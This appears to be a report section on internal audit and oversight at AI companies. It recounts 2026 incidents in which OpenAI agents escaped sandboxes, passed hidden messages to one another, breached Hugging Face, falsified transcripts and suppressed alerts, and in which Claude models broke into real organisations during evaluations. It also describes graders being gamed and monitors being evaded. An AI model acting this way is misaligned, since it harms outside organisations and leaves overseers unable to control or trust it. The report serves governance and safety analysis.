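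Interviews with responsible-AI staff show why such incentives matter. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations and found unclear accountability, misaligned incentives and a tendency to act only under outside pressure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their results were hard to express in the metrics that the companies rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Both studies are consistent with the scenario described by Rismani and colleagues' interviewee, who imagined a product team that liked the advice but was measured on something else. The samples were small and consisted mostly of people working on product ethics before today's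 agents existed, so they are better evidence of how findings get lost than of how often this happens.

Staff accounts from 2026 describe similar pressure. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as saying that the problem is cultural and goes deeper than specific rules. Robinson knew the evidence behind each launch, but his criticism is general and does not show that OpenAI overrode a particular finding. The e-mails that The New York Times described are more specific. In them, executives reportedly put the schedule before better monitoring.

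Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether their companies should release their most advanced models or train more capable ones, according to an Axios report summarised in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested that claim.

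### The cost of reviews and of late discovery

Critics of gates complain that reviews slow research down and that staff under pressure can treat them as a formality. OpenAI's own statements support the first complaint. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it covers. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, and acknowledged in November that its safety requirements slow releases. On the second complaint, Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* (2024) relays a Washington Post report in which an anonymous source said OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

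The main evidence for early review is the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. When the company replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay somewhat overstates how well the system would detect a new attack, because OpenAI built it after learning what had happened in this one.

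Late discovery disrupted research at OpenAI, which paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, put its largest planned run on hold and moved research workloads to more secure systems. Singh reports for Reuters, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Much of the safety work behind the August delays was repair after an incident, although critics of gates could blame the delays on safety work in general.

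An incident can interrupt research even when it is detected early. In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI still halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The article dates the incident to 20 September, which fits the restart on 1 October, while Singh gives 2 September.

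Whether a review is worth the delay depends partly on how common serious faults are. Suppose a review delays each run by two days and catches half of the faults that would otherwise halt work for 14 days. Counting only the schedule, the review saves time overall if more than about 29% of runs have such a fault, since 2 ÷ (0.5 × 14) is about 0.29.

| Situation | Share of runs that must have a serious fault for the review to save time |
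|---|---|
| Two-day review; a fault halts one run for 14 days | 29% |
| Same review, done mostly during preparation, so it delays the run by half a day | 7% |
| Two-day review; a fault halts five runs for 14 days | 6% |

The figures are invented, but they suggest that a company should start reviews early and that a shared weakness justifies much more review than a fault confined to one run. They also leave out harm to other people. A developer that considers only its own schedule will review too little, because some of the harm from a mistake falls on Hugging Face and the other affected organisations. Mowshowitz would accept some interference with outsiders if the possible damage were limited and the company could and did pay for it. He considers the situation very different if the damage could be catastrophic.

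Neither side has published a comparison of how many days reviews took, how many faults they caught, and how long similar faults halted work when nobody caught them. Such a comparison would settle the argument about time. OpenAI could compile much of it from its own records, though its published figures do not separate time spent on reviews from time spent on repairs.

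## What internal warnings did and did not achieve in the 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Staff had noticed related behaviour on three occasions, about six weeks, two weeks and six days earlier. The fullest account of those warnings is the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company published on 26 August. OpenAI dates many of the agents' actions to the minute but seldom identifies the people who saw them, so what is known about what staff saw and did comes from a few sentences that the company chose to include.

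### The six weeks before the break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal service that stores software packages so that the agents could install software. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in this service, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. In an early note, on 12 May, an agent asked the others for a missing file. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

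Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team, or whether the team told anyone. Agents were still exchanging messages and contacting outside addresses in June.

Acting on this warning might have achieved more than acting on any later one. The model that drove the July attack was in training while the message board and the internet route were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of its training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Stopping the training in late May could therefore have kept the model from learning this behavior, as well as closing a security hole. OpenAI does not claim that stopping the training would have prevented the attack.

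On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Investigators traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

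OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Perhaps activity that would alarm a security team anywhere else looked normal in a test of hacking ability. The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use made the service fail late on 4 July.

The failure set off another alert on 5 July, and this time the responders discovered that the agents had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaw. CyberScoop notes that the company took these steps only after the service had failed. An outage stops other people's work, which may be why it got a stronger response than the June alert.

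The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered, although investigators had identified the board eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, adds that rebuilding the service erased the board as a side effect. The evidence survived because the responders had kept a copy of the old storage, but someone had to know that it was worth reading.

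OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The repairs closed the route the responders knew about, but agents found another and reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. By that afternoon they had a new message board. The responders had fixed a software fault without addressing what the agents were trying to do. The rebuilt service had already blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time.

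The break-in at Hugging Face followed, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

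OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using the model family involved, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. So the company apparently lacked a complete list of where its most dangerous model was running.

### Where each warning stopped

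OpenAI has not published an analysis of why the warnings failed to stop the tests, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from its timeline.

| Date | What happened to the warning | Link that was probably missing | Internal audit that could have exposed the gap beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw the messages and the internet access. No wider response is known. | A route to someone with authority over the training | Internal audit function: choose several odd events that staff noticed and trace whom they told |
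| 27 June | On-call staff investigated and advised against stopping. | A rule for stopping | Project audit of the hacking test: ask before launch which events end the run and who ends it |
| 5 July | Responders repaired the service. Their leaders did not know about the messages. | A shared record of earlier sightings | Internal audit function: take past incidents and check whether responders could find related ones |
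| 7 July | The tests resumed once the known flaw was closed. | A common severity scale for security faults and agent behaviour | Project audit of the rules for restarting a test, with a model audit of whether agents still try to get out |
| 19 July | Responders took over five hours to begin stopping the runs. | A time limit for stopping | Internal audit function: trigger an unannounced test alert and time the response |

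The evidence is strongest for the missing rule on 27 June, because the investigators had the relevant facts and OpenAI later introduced a rule for such cases. It is weakest for late May, because the team may have reported what it saw to a manager who decided to continue. If so, a reporting route existed and the failure was the manager's decision.

A yearly audit would probably have missed the agents' behaviour, which developed within a few weeks. But a missing stopping rule or scattered incident records can persist for years, and an auditor could find either without knowing about the message board.

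A project audit might also have questioned the test's design. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators say that some may be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to look for a way around it. A failure analysis of what a persistent agent does with an impossible task would have been directly relevant.

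The warnings are easier to recognise now than they were at the time. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff investigated that spring and correctly dismissed. Continuing on 27 June looks careless if there were three, but if there were 300, stopping for each would have halted much of the testing. Even then, the staff could have stopped for the few alerts in which an agent had left its sandbox.

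Press accounts differ on how much OpenAI has conceded. Axios concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than the company did, because OpenAI did not say whether an earlier response would have been enough.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is extending the monitoring of its models' written reasoning and aims to cover all work in which a model is connected to tools. The monitors check for signs such as deception, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign.

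The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI was also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page, and on tools to find and stop every run of a given test, model or type of work.

The 30-minute rule would have called for a pause on 27 June, because the alert was genuine. The investigators had established that agents were using the package service in ways nobody intended. But someone in a hurry might treat an alert as false once they have an explanation for it, such as that the agents are taking a hacking test. To prevent this, OpenAI would need to specify that an alert is false only if the event did not happen or was authorised.

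The company is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan, which would provide the links missing in the table:

- Triggers based on severity will determine which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each requires. Unauthorised coordination between agents is among them.
- Staff will escalate what they notice themselves, as well as automated alerts.
- The plan will name the teams that must take part, including safety and security staff.
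- It will also state who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

OpenAI lists these changes under "changes made" but describes them in the future tense, so at least part of the procedure was still only planned in August. The company was also still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing (cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions).

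Events in September give some evidence about the changes. Monitoring flagged a model's unplanned internet access within minutes, far faster than in July, and researchers' concerns led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A rule triggered by an alert offers little protection if the model can suppress that alert.

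OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee examined the investigation and repairs. Three days after the disclosure, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI has not said whether the committee heard about the warnings before the attack. The August plan includes automated tests of the technical controls, but no comparable test of whether staff pass an alert on and it reaches someone who can stop a run.

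### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at the company over three visits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirmed that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

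The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that a program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

An auditor would also want to know how reliable the transcripts are. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a separate record that the agents could not alter. The auditor needs to establish which record the agents could alter before relying on either.

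The outside investigation reveals very little about who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the incidents during training in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the May sighting, the advice in June and the leaders' ignorance in July.

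The terms of the work also affect how far readers can rely on it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

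The investigators' access improved over their three visits. After they pointed out gaps in the first sets of data, OpenAI asked them back and supplied a more complete set. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR has since listed what a thorough independent investigation would need, and The Decoder reports that this includes interviews with staff. In interviews, the people on call could explain why they let the run continue, which the transcripts of an agent's actions on 27 June can't show.

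### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

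If leaders missed the warning signs, a shared record and a better escalation route would help. If they understood the signs and continued, they needed a stopping rule that they could not waive on their own, or a director who heard about their decision. OpenAI's account of 5 July describes leaders who missed the signs, but the employees' e-mails reported by The New York Times suggest a decision to continue. The advice given on 27 June could fit either case, depending on what the staff understood about the risk.

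According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Their dates and severity matter more than the total. Cases OpenAI knew about before July would be further warnings, while cases found later may partly reflect better monitoring. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

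The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. This seems to conflict with the timeline in the technical report, in which an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Either way, OpenAI learned of the attack a week or more after it began.

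The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. It wants a judge to order changes in how the company works, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it since the incident, and will keep working with the attorney general. He told Boone that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He does not address the allegation about ignored signs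 in his quoted remarks. No court has ruled on any of the state's claims.

### What Anthropic found in its old evaluations

Pusateri is right that OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 past evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents happened in April.

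Anthropic acted quickly once it began searching on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, identified all three incidents by 24 July, and notified its evaluation partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months because several checks were missing. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, Irregular. Neither company had checked the connections carefully enough before the evaluations began, and no one monitored the evaluation logs in real time, which could have exposed the problem sooner. Both companies could also have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

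People at OpenAI had seen warning signs, but these did not lead to a stop. Anthropic had the evidence in transcripts, but apparently no one had read them with this question in mind. In the four runs that affected one of the organisations, the model wrote that its target appeared to be real, then continued.

After an evaluation, Anthropic usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500, and random sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation and count as one incident, while the other two incidents involved one run each. The chances below assume that the reviewer recognises every break-in.

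| Share of transcripts reviewed | Chance of missing all six runs | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% | 23% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Anthropic has not published the share it sampled. The table suggests that a company should use software to check every transcript for a few specific events, such as an unexpected internet connection, and reserve sampling for more common problems. Anthropic found all three incidents within about a day once it knew what to search for, but it searched only because another company had an accident.

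*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what Anthropic changed. The company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and halted riskier training exercises for several weeks. A new program monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and when it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, state clearly what is off limits, monitor runs as they happen and confirm that the tasks can be solved.

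Anthropic had started a major security effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. OpenAI had a similar gap. Internal auditors might have found both gaps when listing everything they could audit, because evaluations give a powerful model hacking tasks with its usual safeguards switched off. This too is an inference, and the auditors could have assumed, like everyone else, that a test environment holds nothing worth protecting.

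Some internal warnings at Anthropic changed research. In February, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned, a sign that it was learning to please its graders. In April, faulty training exercises were arriving faster than staff could check them, so Anthropic froze changes to the exercises for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems and reinstated those only once they were fixed. This account comes only from Anthropic, but the company lost training time through both decisions and made them before any public incident forced it to.

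In other cases, automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in training longer than they should have. To test the effect of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that a model had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also have a second person recheck a sample of the dismissals, because nobody else has a reason to look at a real fault once a reviewer has marked it as a false alarm.

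## How far a company can audit itself

An internal auditor examines people who influence her pay, her access to evidence and her next job. She can please them without lying, by leaving a subject out of the audit plan, rating a finding "medium" instead of "high", or accepting an explanation she would have questioned from someone less powerful. Each choice is easy to defend, so the directors who read her report may see nothing wrong.

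Many chief audit executives say they have been pressured over what they examine or report. *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (Miller and Rittenberg, 2015) reports a survey of nearly 500 of them in North America. Some 55% said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to examine a high-risk area. The survey doesn't show how often they complied, or how many findings they softened without being asked.

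The pressure could be greater in an AI company. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an auditor who specialises in them has few other places to work. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, whatever the real reason, may also have made their colleagues more careful.

On this view, a clean report may tell the directors more about the auditor's position than about the company.

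### What accounting research has found

Researchers can test this objection in ordinary companies, where some internal audit functions are much better than others. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) used 528 yearly observations of 218 companies from 2000 to 2005. It scored each audit function on its staff's experience, certification and training, its reporting line, its size, and the time it spent on financial audits. Companies with better internal audit showed fewer signs that managers were manipulating profits. They had smaller unusual accruals, meaning that less of their profit unexpectedly rested on accounting estimates instead of cash, and their results less often met or only just beat analysts' forecasts.

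Ege (2015), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, studied more serious behaviour, such as accounting fraud. Companies with better internal audit were less likely to have a known case of misconduct, even after he allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

Both results are correlations, so a company can't use them to estimate how many frauds a better audit team would prevent. An honest chief executive may both hire good auditors and avoid fraud, which would make internal audit look more effective than it is. No database records honesty, so researchers can't control for it directly.

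Another bias works the other way, because researchers can count only misconduct that someone discovers. Suppose good auditors cut the share of companies with misconduct from 9% to 6%, but raise the share of cases discovered from 30% to 45%. Researchers would record misconduct at 2.7% of companies in both groups and conclude that the auditors made no difference.

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) surveyed 189 chief audit executives at large US companies and compared their answers with the quality of the companies' financial reports. Internal audit was linked to better reporting only when it was both competent and independent. This is discouraging for AI companies, which have trouble finding auditors who understand the technology, whether or not they are independent.

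The prospect of promotion also seems to affect how well internal audit works. Some companies use internal audit as a training post for future managers. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found that these companies had worse financial reporting on average, although compensating controls such as effective oversight by the audit committee could help. An AI developer that lent researchers to its audit team for a year would take a similar risk, because the researchers would soon return to the managers they had audited.

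The usual remedy, having internal auditors report directly to the board, can lead them to understate risks. In an experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), experienced internal auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high fraud risk to the audit committee than when they reported it to management, so they gave the committee lower estimates of the risk. Auditors may expect managers to punish them for alarming the directors, so the directors need to protect the auditors' jobs.

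Together, the studies are evidence against the claim that internal audit is always captured. They do not show that it can stop a determined chief executive, and none measured safety.

### Wells Fargo: a risk the auditors knew about

Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of employees at the US bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. On paper, the bank had a sound audit function. It used the three lines model, and its chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. Paul McLinko, who reported to Julian, was responsible for auditing the branches.

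The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) sets out what the two men knew. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, regulates national banks. In 2013 alone, the warnings included the following:

- In January, the head of the bank's investigations unit told one of McLinko's staff that "sales integrity", the bank's term for the problem, was still his main concern. He blamed much of it on sales goals.
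- In March, a presentation ranked it as the second most common type of internal investigation. Julian e-mailed McLinko to ask what the auditors were doing about fraud by staff.
- In August, the investigations unit reported 822 violations in the branch business in a single quarter.
- In October, the Los Angeles Times reported on the misconduct, and Julian raised it with a management risk committee.
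- In November, McLinko learned of allegations against 177 bankers, 30 of whom had lost their jobs.

From 2014 to 2016, the management committee's reports almost always placed sales practices among the bank's five highest risks. Yet the OCC found that both men failed to make sure the audit plans for those years adequately covered the misconduct, and failed to escalate it adequately. The OCC did not accept that monitoring the business could replace testing its controls.

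Other findings are closer to what the objection describes. The OCC concluded that McLinko had failed to stay independent of the business he audited, and that Julian had left three risk events out of his recommendations on incentive pay in 2016. It called the conduct reckless. Recklessness doesn't require a motive, so the case doesn't establish that either man kept quiet to protect his career.

In January 2020, the OCC asked for penalties of $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative judge recommended raising the penalties to $7 million and $1.5 million, and the acting head of the OCC imposed those amounts on 14 January 2025. Both men appealed to a federal court.

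No court ruled on the appeal, so the findings remain those of the agency that brought the charges. The OCC (2025) announced on 25 April that it had settled with the two men for $100,000 and $50,000, along with personal cease-and-desist orders. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) notes that the agency had new leadership by then and that neither man admitted wrongdoing.

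The OCC later settled its last Wells Fargo case, against the bank's former group risk officer, without a fine. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* puts her original penalty at $10 million. An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that all the agency's actions had been warranted. But the two auditors paid less than 2% of what the agency had ordered, which is a weak financial deterrent for future chief auditors, although years of litigation are also a punishment.

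### What carries over to AI companies

The directors of an AI company could compare management's list of the highest risks with the audit plan and ask about every risk the plan does not cover. At Wells Fargo, this comparison might have exposed the gap as early as 2014, even if the directors knew nothing about how the branches worked.

Julian sat on the management committees that discussed the misconduct, and he got much of his information from them. A chief audit executive at an AI company would also learn a lot from sitting on its safety committee. But after months of agreeing that management is dealing with a problem, she may find it awkward to write a finding against management. Attending without a vote would help, and so would a rule requiring her to write separately to the directors about any top risk that stays unresolved for two quarters.

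Other parts of the case apply poorly to AI companies. Opening an account without the customer's consent is clearly wrong, and it happened so often that even a small sample of the investigation files would have been alarming. With an AI model, people may disagree about whether a behaviour is a fault at all, and the serious cases can be very rare. For example, Anthropic's evaluations led to break-ins in six of 141,006 runs.

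Julian and McLinko argued that the OCC should judge them only by the IIA's standards, which their experts said they had met. The OCC replied that those standards are a general baseline, and applied its own handbook and rules for large banks. No comparable handbook exists for auditors of frontier AI, so an auditor could follow every IIA rule, miss important risks, and still have a good defence.

The other big difference is time. The bank's auditors could have corrected their mistake in any of three annual plans. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the agents' first messages to one another and the attack on Hugging Face. An AI company would need a rule that its auditors change the audit plan within weeks when a new top risk appears.

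### How much an outside check can establish

The IIA already requires an outside assessment of every internal audit function at least once every five years. Major AI models arrive about 110 days apart on average, so about 16 would appear between assessments five years apart. The assessors would also look mainly at whether the auditors follow professional standards, and the Wells Fargo case shows that this may reveal little about whether the audits work.

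*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the developer as a whole and say how much confidence their conclusions deserve. It defines four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they can do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; a little internal information | Test one system; review the documents the company provides | Yes |
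| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, safety cases, decision records, past incidents | Repeat some internal tests; ask staff how they make decisions in practice | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | The inner workings of all models | Examine any area that concerns them | No |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance in full | Detect active attempts to deceive them | No |

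Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and recommend that the leading developers reach level 2 soon. Several of the listed contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all assess AI companies, so the proposal would create more work for their employers. The levels are still useful because readers can ask which one any outside report reached.

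Outsiders could properly check internal audit only at level 2 or higher, where they could pick an old finding, read the escalation log and the decision record, and interview the engineer and the executive separately. At level 1, they would see only an organisation chart that includes an audit department.

The proposal also explains how an accurate audit can mislead. Auditors may examine a company's flagship product and miss a riskier internal version. They may test a model before someone gives it a new tool, or check the security of the public service and overlook where the company stores its model weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Internal auditors make these mistakes too, but they can learn about a new tool on the day a team connects it.

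### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, both companies promised to let outsiders work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will be able to follow training, talk directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Checking those commitments is close to internal audit.

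Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says funding should eventually come from a pool or from governments. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. They were already business partners. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) announced a deal under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. A harsh report could therefore damage a product that Accenture helps its own clients use.

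On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes evaluators independent. As The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports, they wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own money to take part. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

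OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. They differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Promised to match an employee's; details still open | Evaluators can report incidents; no settled rules on how |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Not clear from public accounts | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
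| METR, at OpenAI | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Not clear from public accounts |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Not clear from public accounts | Six weeks; selected models, alignment tests and their results; approved researchers | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Not clear from public accounts | Models' internals and training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

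Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is valuable because readers will at least know where the gap is.

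None of this gives outside assessors the access an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that nobody gets to read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably deter an engineer with a complaint about an executive. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

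Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company should not have the final say on much of what outsiders investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessment's terms support the criticism. A bigger gap for internal audit is that, as Mowshowitz observes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine models, tests and monitors, leaving OpenAI to check whether on-call staff now pause a run when the rules require it, a step that went wrong in June.

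Outside evaluators can produce useful results even with limited access. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers, who had access to the code, found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The monitoring system is one of OpenAI's most important safeguards, so these findings count against relying on insiders alone. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

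A company could give up more control over its auditors' funding and appointments. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of the board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, recommends funding that the company cannot take back, fixed terms for members, removal only for cause, and published decisions to which the company must respond. By the board's own count, it has made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. But ruling on individual posts is easier than examining training runs. The same protections would suit a chief audit executive, whose budget and dismissal could be decided by the directors alone.

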